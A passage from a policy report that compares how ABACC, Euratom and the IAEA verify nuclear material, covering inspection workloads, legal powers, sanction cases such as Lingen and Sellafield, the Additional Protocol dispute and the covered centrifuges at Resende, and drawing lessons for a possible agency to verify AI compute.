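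ABACC deals with this at conversion and fuel fabrication plants through short-notice random inspections. The operator must record each delivery and shipment before knowing whether anyone will come to check it. If a cheat had to falsify ten deliveries in a year and inspectors had a 20% chance of checking each one, the chance of getting away with all ten would be 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Inspectors can therefore check a minority of deliveries and still make a long-running fraud very risky.

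Unannounced inspections are particularly useful at enrichment plants, where staff might otherwise rearrange the centrifuges and put them back before a scheduled visit. ABACC carried out 17 unannounced inspections in 2024, 15 of them in Brazil. Its report does not list the plants, but Brazil's three enrichment facilities probably account for many of the inspections.

Unannounced inspections are difficult for ABACC to arrange because it always sends inspectors from the other country. ABACC must bring an Argentine engineer to Brazil before she can arrive unannounced at Resende, and she may have to wait in the country without the operator knowing when she will appear. This takes her away from her regular job for longer than the inspection lasts.

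### What a year of inspections takes

ABACC's work in 2024 divided between the two countries as follows.

| | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Checks of the yearly stocktake | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Design visits | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

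The first three kinds of inspection total 112, and the design visits bring the number of activities to 173. The 543 inspector-days average about 7 per facility across 75 facilities, but Brazil's facilities received about 15 days each and Argentina's about 3. Half of the facilities are laboratories, stores and other sites outside the main categories of plant, and six of the 75 entries include one still under construction.

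The year was also unusual because the Angra 2 power station on the Brazilian coast moved spent fuel into a dry store between April and September, and ABACC inspectors were there almost continuously to watch. Marzo, who was Secretary that year, wrote that this helped to raise the total inspection effort by nearly 40%. According to the same report's summary, effort rose by 60% and the inspectors' "availability" by 40%. If the summary is right, inspectors spent only about 340 days in plants in 2023, or between four and five per facility. Argentina was also moving spent fuel at its Atucha I plant, where ABACC relied on an unattended monitoring system. At Angra 2, it used such a system for only part of the work.

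Availability seems to include travel, preparation or waiting, though ABACC does not define it. In 2024 it came to about 1,210 inspector-days, more than twice the 543 that inspectors spent at facilities. Dunlap's figure of 889 inspector-days for 2020 is much closer to this kind of total, so it probably should not be compared with the 543. An agency that planned only for the days its inspectors spent inside plants would have far too few people.

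For 2025, ABACC lists 119 inspections at 75 facilities, 98 inspectors and 45 installed cameras. The nuclear material under its safeguards grew from 4,655 to 4,780 significant quantities. Its published figures for that year do not include inspector-days, so it is unclear how much inspection effort fell after the work at Angra 2 ended.

All this costs relatively little. Dunlap, citing a 2018 statement by Marzo, puts ABACC's budget at about $5 million a year, which Argentina and Brazil share equally. The current budget may be different. That is about $67,000 a year for each of the 75 facilities, or about $9,200 for each of the 543 inspector-days in 2024. The daily figure mostly reflects the cost of maintaining a permanent office, equipment and training for a small number of visits.

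Both unit costs probably understate what a new agency, including one for AI compute, would spend. ABACC does not have to build laboratories or employ its inspectors all year, and it shares equipment with the IAEA. A new agency without a mature industry to borrow from would have to pay for more of this itself.

### Inspectors from the industry

Fernández Moreno, Peixoto's Argentine counterpart, told Dunlap that ABACC's inspectors know the technical details of any facility they visit, whereas IAEA inspectors may not. Many signs of cheating are suspicious only to someone who knows what is normal. For example, an engineer from a fuel factory knows roughly how much scrap a production line leaves and would notice if another factory claimed to lose three times as much, while a general inspector might accept the explanation. The inspectors also take what they learn back to their own plants, where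 it may help colleagues keep better accounts.

But part-time inspectors can get out of practice. The 55 people whom ABACC called on in 2024 spent an average of only ten days each at facilities. Partly for this reason, ABACC trains them often, and 51 inspectors took its courses and workshops that year. Plant operators help with some of the teaching. When ABACC ran a course on Brazilian enrichment plants for six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA, the speakers included staff from the Brazilian navy's technology centre and from the state company that owns the Resende plant (ABACC, 2025). These staff know the equipment better than anyone else, but the inspectors they teach will later have to question what they say.

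Inspectors who work for the nuclear industry have a conflict of interest, but inspecting the other country's plants removes the worst of it. A Brazilian engineer has no job to lose at an Argentine plant and no national reason to hide its faults. If the two governments distrust each other, he may even look harder than a neutral inspector would. However, an inspector from the neighbouring country's industry could learn commercial secrets, as Brazilian officials once feared.

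A more serious worry is that the two industries might go easy on each other. An Argentine who reports an embarrassing discrepancy in Brazil knows that Brazilians will soon inspect plants where his colleagues work. Both governments also want the world to believe their programmes are peaceful, and together they nominate every inspector and appoint every commissioner. Peixoto and Fernández Moreno contrasted ABACC with Euratom, which they said does not answer to national nuclear authorities. Dunlap nevertheless calls ABACC independent of the two countries' political leaders. Both descriptions can be true of its daily work, but the governments would have great influence in a serious dispute.

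There seems to be no public case of an ABACC inspector overlooking a violation to protect either country's nuclear industry. This is weak reassurance because outsiders cannot see individual findings. The arrangement should work well if one country cheats and the other wants to know, but it offers much less protection if both prefer not to find out. In that case, other governments have to rely on the IAEA's inspectors.

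## How does Euratom verify nuclear material inside the European Union?

Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, not for any member state, and the companies they inspect have a legal duty to let them in. Six states founded Euratom by treaty in 1957, and it now covers all 27 members of the European Union. The inspectorate dates from 1960, and by the end of that year it had carried out inspections in every member state that had nuclear plants. If a government obstructs inspections, the Commission can take it to court, whereas ABACC depends on its two governments wanting to check each other.

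### Duties on companies as well as states

The safeguards rules are in Articles 77 to 85 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). Article 77 makes the Commission responsible for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its holder has declared. The Commission must also check that the Community keeps any safeguards commitments it has made to supplier countries.

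Anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation must describe it to the Commission and keep records of its nuclear material. A Spanish fuel company therefore reports directly to the Commission, and would have to do so even if the Spanish government stopped supporting safeguards. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023) describes the system as an exclusive competence of the Community, so a member state cannot replace it with a national one.

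The Commission consults a government before an inspector's first assignment in that country, and this consultation covers all of the inspector's later assignments there. Inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people that deal with safeguarded material, as far as their task requires. The government can send officials to accompany them, but they must not delay the inspection. If someone refuses entry, the Commission applies for an order from the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. If that would take too long, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get access.

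The Commission can impose four sanctions on a company, in rising order of severity:

- a warning
- the loss of benefits such as financial or technical assistance
- up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the national government choose together
- the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material

The available sanctions do not include fines. If a government is at fault, the Commission can set it a deadline to fix the problem. If the government misses the deadline, the Commission or another member state can take the case directly to the Court.

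Under Article 86, the Community also owns all special fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium) under its safeguards. This changes little in daily business, because companies keep an unlimited right to use and consume material they have lawfully acquired.

### What a fuel factory has to file

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) requires the operator of a new fuel factory to submit a preliminary description before construction starts, as soon as it has settled the main design options. The complete description is due at least 200 days before the first uranium arrives. Inspectors can then ask for a measuring point or a camera position while it is still cheap to add one.

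The Commission next consults the operator and the government and writes rules for that factory. These "particular safeguard provisions" divide the site into material balance areas and specify where staff must measure the uranium, how often they must take stock, and how cameras and seals will be used. The Commission issues them as a legal decision addressed to the company. If it wants special services from the operator, it pays for them at cost.

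Once the factory holds uranium, the operator must report every change in its stock, or that there was none, within 15 days of the end of each month. It must take a full physical inventory every calendar year, no more than 14 months after the last one, and tell the Commission at least 40 days ahead how it will do so. Within 30 days of the inventory, it must send a list of everything it found and a balance showing any material unaccounted for. If uranium may have gone missing, or something has happened that would let a person remove it, the operator must send a special report without delay.

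Some duties depend on how useful the material would be to a bomb-maker, which the regulation measures in "effective kilograms". One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of uranium enriched to 4% is therefore 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms, and a tonne enriched to 3% is 0.9. An operator exporting the 4% batch outside the Community must tell the Commission at least eight working days before packing it. The 3% batch would normally need no notice, unless the operator's shipments to the same country exceeded one effective kilogram within 12 months.

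The regulation came into force on 6 July 2025 and replaced one from 2005. According to the European Commission (2025), a 2022 evaluation found that the old rules worked but were gradually becoming less effective as technology changed. The new version reduces the requirements for universities and others with small amounts of material, requires more electronic reporting, and adds forms for installations due to open soon, such as deep repositories for spent fuel. It also brings safeguards into the design stage of complex plants.

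The new forms for accounting reports have a different starting date from the changes made that July, and the old guidelines stay in use until the Commission adopts new ones, according to the Council of the European Union's *Statement by the Council and the Commission* (2025). Twenty years between versions may be acceptable for uranium, whose physics does not change, but an agency that checked AI chips would have to rewrite its forms far more often.

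### The inspectors

Euratom's on-site methods are much like ABACC's. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections*, inspectors use portable and fixed measuring equipment, cameras and seals at large plants, and may use simpler methods at small ones. They can also ask a large plant for an up-to-date electronic list of its inventory.

Unlike ABACC's part-time inspectors, Euratom's are permanent EU officials with security clearance. In 2016 Euratom had more than 130 inspectors, and almost 60% of them had done the job for over 15 years. They carried out 1,167 inspections that year, nearly a tenth of them unannounced, compared with ABACC's 112 inspections in 2024. Euratom's total is probably lower now, because the 2016 figure includes British sites, which it no longer covers.

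Even a staff of this size cannot easily watch everything its cameras record. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, has built an AI tool that cuts the number of events inspectors must review by hand by 98%, according to its *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* (2026). The centre claims that the tool still catches everything that matters, but this is the developer's own assessment. A clever cheat would try to make a violation look like one of the events that the software discards.

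### Lingen, 1990: uranium in the "empty" containers

On 8 May 1990, workers at the Advanced Nuclear Fuels factory in Lingen, in north-west Germany, took a box of uranium pellets off a pallet, leaving three other boxes on it in two containers. Someone left the pallet outside, next to the store for empty containers, and forgot about it.

Three days later, staff were returning 72 empty containers to the company's American parent in Richland, Washington, and a worker loaded the forgotten pallet with them. The employee in charge noticed labels warning of radioactive material, but he assumed the containers were empty because they were standing among the empties, and he replaced the labels with ones marking them as empty. A lorry took the load to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane flew it to Seattle.

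Staff at Richland found the uranium on 15 May during a routine radiation check. Lingen had not noticed it was missing. The company informed the Commission the next day.

The danger was small because the three boxes, which weighed about 147 kg, held at most about 5 kg of uranium-235, less than a tenth of a significant quantity. The seals also showed that nobody had removed any of it. *Commission Decision 90/413/Euratom* (1990) accepted that the company had not intended to divert anything. But the company had exported uranium without notice and failed to record the change in its stock. The rules written for Lingen required notice even of exports this small, well below one effective kilogram. The Commission blamed a series of negligent acts and the lack of any back-up check.

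The Commission decided that a warning would be too mild and put the factory under administration for four months, the longest period the treaty allows. *Commission Decision 90/465/Euratom* (1990) records that the German government approved the choice of administrators in a letter of 15 August. The administrators could see every document, enter every office and give any instruction to managers or staff, but only on safeguards.

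In October the company asked the Court of Justice to annul the sanction. Under the treaty, an appeal automatically suspends a sanction, so the Commission had to ask the judges to enforce it in the meantime. They agreed on 7 December, according to the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990), only two weeks before the four months ran out. By then the company had said it did not object to the administration continuing. A company that did object could have used the appeal to delay the sanction.

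The Court also noted that the factory had received more than 350 consignments from Richland since 1979 and had returned the containers each time without such a mistake. Four months under administration may therefore look harsh, but the recipient found this mistake, not Euratom's inspectors. A stocktake that summer would probably have shown that the boxes were gone, but only weeks after they had crossed the Atlantic.

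### Dounreay and Sellafield: accounts that did not add up

After a stocktake in March 1991, Euratom's inspectors told the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority that some transfers were missing from its records at Dounreay in northern Scotland, where it ran a plant that recovered uranium from scrap. The Authority made changes that August, but some transfers still went unrecorded. In November its own stocktake showed far too much uranium unaccounted for, and the Authority shut the plant.

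Investigators then found unmeasured uranium in tanks and solvent, and material that staff had left out of the count. After a complete wash-out and a recount, the gap was no longer statistically different from zero. The European Commission still issued a warning in *Commission Decision 92/194/Euratom* (1992). It did not allege diversion, but an operator whose figures could vary so widely would have struggled to notice a real theft.

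Sellafield, in north-west England, was a harder case because the British government owned the operator and some of the material was almost impossible to measure. According to Mahony's *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield*, one storage pond, B30, held about 1,300 kg of plutonium by some estimates, including 400 kg in a sludge of corroded fuel at the bottom. That total would be more than 160 significant quantities. Inspectors first visited the pond in 1986 but could not reach its contents to check them. In 2004 the energy commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, complained that Britain had broken every commitment it had made since 2000. She announced that the Commission would take it to court, though a ruling would not make the corroded fuel easier to measure.

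Sellafield also had accounting problems. In February 2005 inspectors found that nearly 30 kg of plutonium, almost four significant quantities, was unaccounted for, the environmental news site edie reported. A year later the European Commission issued a formal warning. *Commission Decision 2006/626/Euratom* (2006) covers only the quality of Sellafield's accounting and reporting, and does not find that any material was lost or diverted. According to edie, the unaccounted-for plutonium did not directly prompt the warning. The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'* reported that the operator had four months to fix its procedures and six more to show that the changes worked.

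The operator appealed on 27 April 2006, and the warning was suspended about ten weeks after it had taken effect. Both sides then paused the court case and negotiated. They agreed on a programme of improvements and met regularly to review it, and Commission staff checked the results on site. Once satisfied, the Commission withdrew the warning in August 2009, according to its *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010). Even the mildest sanction therefore took three and a half years to settle, mostly through negotiation.

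The Commission still uses these powers. *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021) records its June 2021 warning to a Portuguese nuclear research centre that had declared its installation late and could not produce a reliable inventory. But in all four sanction cases the fault was an operator's poor control of its material, so none tested what the Commission would do if a government were behind a diversion. The third sanction, administration, would then be of little use, because the same government would have to agree on the administrator.

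### Material that the inspectors leave alone

Euratom inspectors check that nuclear material is used as its holder has declared. The treaty does not limit the uses a holder may declare, and it does not forbid nuclear weapons. Article 84 also exempts defence material from inspection while a plant is specially processing it for military purposes, and afterwards if it is kept in a military establishment under an operational plan.

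Among today's members this mainly benefits France, the only one with nuclear weapons. A French operator that declared plutonium as reactor fuel and then moved it into a warhead would break the treaty. If the operator declared the plutonium for defence from the start, Euratom's inspectors would stop tracking the material once the special processing began. Some French plants handle both civil and military material, so the 2025 regulation has a separate chapter for them. The other 26 members have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspects there alongside Euratom.

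ABACC's rules are stricter on this point and cover even the Brazilian navy's enrichment plants. If a compute agreement copied Euratom's military exemption, a government could evade the agreement by moving a forbidden training run into a military data centre.

The inspectors' right of entry also depends on known material. They can go wherever people handle material or equipment under safeguards. This gives them broad access at declared sites but is much less helpful for finding secret ones, and Euratom has no satellites or intelligence service of its own to help locate them.

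### What leaving involved for the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom left Euratom when it left the EU, and the Commission's inspectors stopped covering it at the end of 2020. Because Euratom had handled safeguards, Britain had to build a national system. Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act in 2018, and detailed regulations followed in 2019. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already supervised nuclear safety, took over the inspections.

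Britain also needed new safeguards agreements with the IAEA, and cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and Euratom, so nuclear trade could continue. Ownership of the plutonium and enriched uranium in Britain had to pass from the Community to the companies that held them.

Five years on, the system seems to work. According to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*, ONR made 20 on-site inspections that year. It took no formal action after 18 of them and asked for improvements after the other two. ONR oversees 67 material balance areas and more than 130 small holders, mostly universities, research centres and small businesses. It sent the IAEA over a thousand reports with about half a million lines of accounts, and the IAEA said it was satisfied.

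British regulations and the IAEA agreement require accounts in different formats, so the records at British sites do not fully match the reports that the IAEA receives. The government is revising the 2019 regulations after a review.

The larger change is that a British regulator now inspects British operators, whereas until the end of 2020 Commission officials could inspect civil nuclear material anywhere in Britain. The IAEA also made 31 inspections in 2025, but only at the four facilities it had chosen, on two sites. Britain's neighbours have therefore lost much of their independent view of its civil programme. This matters less for a country that openly has nuclear weapons than for one that has promised never to build them. Britain could also rely on an experienced regulator and a large nuclear industry, which a smaller state leaving such a system might not have.

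### How Euratom differs from ABACC

| | ABACC | Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the inspectors? | Nuclear bodies in Argentina and Brazil, which release them for short missions | The European Commission, as permanent officials |
| Who is bound? | The two governments, which regulate their own operators | Operators directly, as well as governments |
| Who can punish? | No joint body; a government can suspend or end the agreement if the other seriously breaks it | The Commission can sanction companies, and the Court of Justice can rule against governments |

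Euratom inspectors do not return to jobs in the industry after an inspection, so they have less reason to be lenient with a plant. This requires a large permanent staff, whereas ABACC spends little on its inspectors between missions. Each ABACC inspector also comes from the country with the most to lose if the inspected country cheats, an advantage Euratom lacks.

Euratom receives a factory's nuclear material accounts directly from the factory, because European law binds the company itself. ABACC receives them through the national authority, so a government that wanted to hide something could alter or delay them. A government in the European Union could still pressure the company, but the company would be breaking European law if it gave in.

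Euratom and ABACC differ most in how they handle punishment. If Argentina or Brazil breaks their 1991 agreement, the other country can suspend or end it and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States. Ending the agreement would also end the inspections when the other country most needed them. Euratom can punish a company and keep inspecting it, as it did at Lingen.

But Euratom could not do this without a court and an executive that its members also obey on many other matters. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power, through its AI Office, to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea share no such institutions, so if they set up an inspection agency together, it would start out much more like ABACC.

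## Why does the IAEA also inspect, and whose conclusion counts?

The IAEA inspects alongside ABACC and Euratom because other governments have little reason to trust a region's inspections of itself. Brazil and Argentina might be satisfied with each other's compliance while Chile or the United States still had doubts. The Soviet Union raised this objection to Euratom in the 1960s, during the NPT negotiations, because Euratom's inspectors would be checking West Germany on behalf of its allies.

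Both regions ended up with two inspectorates. ABACC and Euratom share their findings with the IAEA, which takes its own measurements and reaches the conclusion that the rest of the world relies on.

### The compromise with Euratom

The NPT lets members without nuclear weapons make their safeguards agreement with the IAEA as a group. Euratom's members had hosted its inspectors for years and did not want a second, unrelated set. When they signed the NPT, they announced that any agreement with the IAEA would have to leave Euratom's rights and duties intact.

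Seven Euratom members without nuclear weapons signed the agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in Brussels on 5 April 1973 (INFCIRC/193; text in the Centre for International Law's *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands*, 1973). Article 3 requires the IAEA to verify the "findings of the Community's system of safeguards", partly through its own measurements and observations. Other articles require the IAEA to make full use of Euratom's system and all parties to avoid unnecessary duplication.

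A protocol to the agreement sets out the working arrangements. Operators report to Euratom, which, as the IAEA explained at the time, does a preliminary check of the accounts. Euratom sends them on to the IAEA every month. Before an inspection, Euratom lists the items its inspectors will check, and the IAEA uses the list to decide whether it needs to attend. IAEA inspectors attend at the same time as Euratom's and, where this is enough for their purposes, only watch them work. They can do more if the two organisations have agreed on it beforehand, or if something unforeseen makes it essential and urgent. Samples for both organisations normally come from the same randomly chosen batches. Euratom also gives the IAEA its working papers from the inspections the IAEA attended and its reports on the rest.

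The IAEA therefore relied heavily on Euratom. It also could not exceed the inspection effort agreed for each plant, as long as Euratom met its own obligations. But the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, can overrule a favourable conclusion from the regional body. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council. Euratom's members can take most disputes over the agreement to five arbitrators, but they cannot take that finding to arbitration.

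### What the IAEA changed for ABACC

Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement (INFCIRC/435) in Vienna on 13 December 1991, and it came into force on 4 March 1994. The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) closely follows the Euratom model, though several terms differ. As with Euratom, the IAEA verifies the regional system's findings, takes its own measurements, makes full use of ABACC's work and avoids unnecessary duplication.

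| | Euratom, 1973 | ABACC, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Peaceful nuclear activities | All nuclear activities |
| Role of IAEA inspectors | Watch Euratom's inspectors where that is enough | Work jointly with ABACC where feasible |
| Agreed inspection effort at each plant | A maximum in normal conditions | The actual effort in normal conditions |
| Independent conclusions | Implied by the IAEA's duty to verify | An explicit principle for both agencies |
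| How long the agreement lasts | As long as the states belong to the NPT | As long as both countries belong to the Common System |

Most of these changes favour a more independent IAEA. By 1991 the agency had long experience of watching Euratom's inspectors and was reviewing that arrangement, so its negotiators probably did not want to repeat it.

The IAEA also promised to treat ABACC no less favourably than any regional system with comparable independence and technical effectiveness. In 1991 that could only mean Euratom, so ABACC could claim Euratom's privileges once it was as independent and effective. The agreement lists what the IAEA should consider when it judges ABACC's effectiveness and decides how much to inspect, including whether reports arrive promptly, whether they match the IAEA's own measurements, how much material is unaccounted for, and how far plant operators are independent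 of ABACC's safeguards. The last factor is sensitive for ABACC because it borrows its inspectors from the industry.

Safeguards agreements cap the IAEA's routine inspections regardless of how well ABACC does. For a plant that handles uranium enriched to no more than 5%, the annual cap is a third of an inspector-year, or 100 inspector-days, plus 0.4 inspector-days for each effective kilogram in the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger. A hypothetical factory that processed 300 tonnes of uranium at 4% each year would handle 480 effective kilograms, so its cap would be 100 + 192, or 292 inspector-days. The IAEA must stay as far below the cap as effective safeguards allow, and good work by ABACC is one reason to go lower.

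The last row of the table shows a weakness. If Argentina or Brazil left the Common System, the agreement with the IAEA would by its own terms end too, at the time other governments would most want inspectors there. Letters exchanged between 1997 and 2000, which the IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991 Between the Republic of Argentina* (1991) lists as amendments, connect the agreement to the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Both countries would therefore still have to accept IAEA safeguards of some kind. But they might have to negotiate a new agreement, and inspections could lapse in the meantime.

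### Two inspectors for one job

The IAEA's arrangement with Euratom was meant to avoid duplicated work but produced a great deal of it. For example, weighing a container takes two people if an IAEA inspector has to watch a Euratom inspector do it. At some plants, the organisations instead used "joint teams" that carried out inspections together. The European Commission (1979) cited joint teams as one of the solutions for carrying out the agreement, and described delicate compromises after "lengthy and difficult discussions" with the IAEA.

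Two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, later described the wasted effort in *Safeguards in the European Union*. Fuel factories took 60% of the inspection effort under the agreement. One uranium fuel factory needed 450 IAEA inspector-days a year, and two plants making mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, needed about 650 and 400. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in the region and Euratom probably took at least as many, although about half the total would have been enough. The two organizations sent their samples to separate laboratories and were developing different video surveillance systems.

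Euratom agreed with this diagnosis. *How EURATOM evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA* (1997) reports that a joint review in 1991 found inspections in the region "vastly in excess" of the IAEA's work elsewhere. On 28 April 1992 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, António Cardoso e Cunha, signed the New Partnership Approach. Its main principle was "one job, one person", meaning that one inspector does a task for both organisations and each runs enough quality checks to trust the result. The agreement made official what joint teams had often done informally.

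At an ordinary power reactor, for example, inspectors check the yearly stocktake and make three shorter visits at quarterly intervals. One inspector from either Euratom or the IAEA can make each shorter visit. Euratom staff can also install and remove the cameras, so the IAEA needs to know that nobody has tampered with a camera or pointed it at the wrong place. Each camera is therefore sealed and carries a device that records its location. Staff from both organisations review the recordings together in Luxembourg.

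Blix told the IAEA's Board that June that he would not accept arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The IAEA needed access to all necessary information and had to be able to draw its own conclusions. Under the new approach, it could therefore use a Euratom inspector's measurement as evidence, but it could not simply adopt Euratom's conclusion.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo give these figures for the IAEA's inspector-days per year:

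| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uranium fuel factory in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| First mixed-oxide fuel factory | 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel factory | 410 | 290 |
| All plants under the agreement | 3,000 | 1,200 |

The total fell by 60%, but sharing was only part of the reason. Two large plants closed during the same period, and the first mixed-oxide factory was not operating fully. The three factories in the table account for 825 of the 1,800 days saved, and the article does not divide the remainder between the closures and the new approach. The German factory is probably the best evidence of the new approach's effect, because the officials attributed the drop there to fewer visits and to sending one inspector on interim visits. The IAEA used some of the saved time for safeguards in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

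Euratom had over thirty years of experience, its own laboratories and a large staff when the IAEA agreed to this. ABACC had none of these when the Quadripartite Agreement came into force, which helps explain why it needed three years, by Marzo's account, to win over the IAEA's inspectors. The inspectors had good reason to wait, because the agreement ties the IAEA's reliance on ABACC to a record of prompt and accurate reports, which a new agency cannot have. Figures for how much ABACC and the IAEA now save by working together do not seem to be public.

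A group of states that set up an agency for AI compute would face the same doubts, but would have no established worldwide inspectorate to vouch for it. The group would have to convince outsiders directly or persuade them to send observers.

### What balanced accounts can miss

Suppose an enrichment plant receives a tonne of natural uranium, which contains 7.11 kg of uranium-235. If the plant enriches the uranium to 4% for reactor fuel and leaves waste at 0.3%, it should produce about 111 kg of product and 889 kg of waste. The product would contain 4.44 kg of uranium-235 and the waste 2.67 kg, which add up to the original 7.11 kg. Inspectors who weighed the cylinders and measured their enrichment would notice a serious shortfall.

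Suppose the operator secretly brings in a second tonne of uranium, enriches it between inspections and takes it away. The accounts for the first tonne would still balance. Cameras, surprise visits and dust samples might catch the operator at a declared plant, but they would not help if the second tonne went to a plant the government had never declared.

Inspectors can check declared material if they have access to known sites and good measurements. To find undeclared activity, such as a secret plant, they first need a reason to look in a particular place. That could be a satellite image, a suspicious purchase or a uranium particle that the state's declared activities don't explain. They then need the right to go there.

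The agreements with Euratom and ABACC were written mainly for the first task. Under the Quadripartite Agreement, IAEA inspectors on routine visits may go only to agreed "strategic points", the places in a plant where they can measure and monitor the flow of material. To go anywhere else, the IAEA can request a special inspection, but the government and ABACC must both agree. A refusal would go to the Board, which can demand urgent action.

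Iraq and North Korea exposed the limits of this system in the early 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been working on a bomb at both declared and undeclared sites. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, recounts that American satellite pictures of a North Korean site showed a two-storey building reduced to one storey, and that samples from the site also raised suspicion. North Korea refused a special inspection and threatened to leave the NPT. An article published by the IAEA in 1996 concluded that improving safeguards only at declared plants was nearing the limit of what it could achieve.

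The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must describe activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and give inspectors short-notice access to more places. The EU's members without nuclear weapons accepted a joint protocol, which took effect in 2004. In those states, Euratom and the IAEA now share inspections of declared plants, and the IAEA has wider powers to look for undeclared ones.

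### Why Brazil and Argentina refused the Additional Protocol

Brazil and Argentina have long declined to sign the Additional Protocol. Critics complain that the IAEA therefore cannot give the same assurance about them that it gives about other countries, though they do not usually accuse either country of hiding anything. The EU (2026) told the IAEA's Board in June that additional protocols are "indispensable" if the agency is to provide credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities. The IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states, and without a protocol Argentina and Brazil cannot be among them. Critics also worry that other countries that can enrich uranium, as Brazil can, could cite its example when they refuse to sign.

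Brazil replies that the bargain is already unequal. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out accepting additions to the NPT that widen the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament. Brazil's constitution limits nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and Argentine inspectors visit all its declared plants, including the navy's. Both countries argue that ABACC gives assurances that few others can match. Argentina also has a practical reason not to sign the Additional Protocol alone, since the IAEA would then have wider rights in Argentina than in Brazil.

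The dispute came to a head in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree common rules for nuclear exports. In June 2011 the group tightened its rules for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. A buyer would need to have an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", be applying safeguards agreements with the IAEA that include a regional accounting and control arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board. In practice the second option fitted only Argentina and Brazil. Both were members of the group, which decides by consensus, so either could have blocked a rule that excluded it.

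Both sides could claim success, because supporters of the protocol could read "pending this" as a promise that it would come eventually, while Argentina and Brazil had no deadline to meet. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich (2012), in *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers*, describe inspections under ABACC as following a "strict model". But strict inspections of declared plants do not replace powers to look for undeclared ones, and the NSG treated the two as equivalent.

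ABACC therefore protected its members in this dispute by giving them a respectable alternative to offer and sparing other exporters an argument with two members of their own group. It did little to address the critics' concern. The Common System covers all nuclear material in both countries, but mainly by requiring them to declare it. Like Euratom, ABACC has no intelligence service to find material that a government leaves out. Its inspectors know people in the other country's industry and might hear of something unusual, though nobody can measure how often that would happen.

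### Hidden centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende and refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges, which were hidden behind panels. The government argued that its engineers had developed an unusually efficient design and that foreign inspectors might reveal it to competitors. The inspectors could still measure the uranium that went in and came out, and in Brazil's view that was all they needed.

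Critics thought this exception was badly timed and made for the wrong kind of plant. The IAEA was pressing Iran for fuller access, and Iran could ask for the same treatment. Some also suspected that the panels concealed technology Brazil had obtained from abroad. Another objection was that weighing the declared cylinders cannot rule out secret production in the same machines, as the example of the second tonne shows.

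The pipes between centrifuges matter more to inspectors than the design of a single machine. Each centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so operators connect many of them in stages. A plant laid out for reactor fuel would usually need different connections, or several passes, to make weapon-grade uranium efficiently. Inspectors who can see the pipes and valves have a good chance of noticing a change, even if they never see inside a machine. By the end of 2004 the two sides had agreed that inspectors would see the equipment around the centrifuges, while the centrifuges themselves stayed covered.

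Brazil had a better legal argument than many of its critics recognised. The Quadripartite Agreement requires the IAEA to protect "technological secrets" and allows measuring points at especially sensitive plants to be chosen with those secrets in mind. It also lets a government keep sensitive design documents on its own premises, where IAEA staff can read but not copy them. The 1973 agreement with Euratom also protects commercial and industrial secrets and allows the same treatment of documents, but it has no equivalent clause on measuring points. Brazil and Argentina had evidently expected this argument when they negotiated their agreement.

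But the same agreement requires the IAEA to reach its own conclusion, even with ABACC in place. A favourable report from Argentine inspectors would have reassured Argentina, but not governments that already doubted whether a region could vouch for itself. The settlement depended on what the IAEA's own staff could see, so ABACC seems to have eased the dispute only slightly. The agreement its members had negotiated helped more, because it gave Brazil recognised grounds for keeping the panels while requiring it to let the IAEA do its work.

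Data centre owners would probably ask for similar protection for their chips and customers. Resende is a useful precedent because the two sides looked for the evidence that inspectors needed and left the rest covered. It also shows that such a compromise can take months to negotiate and leave some outsiders suspicious.

### Fuel for a submarine

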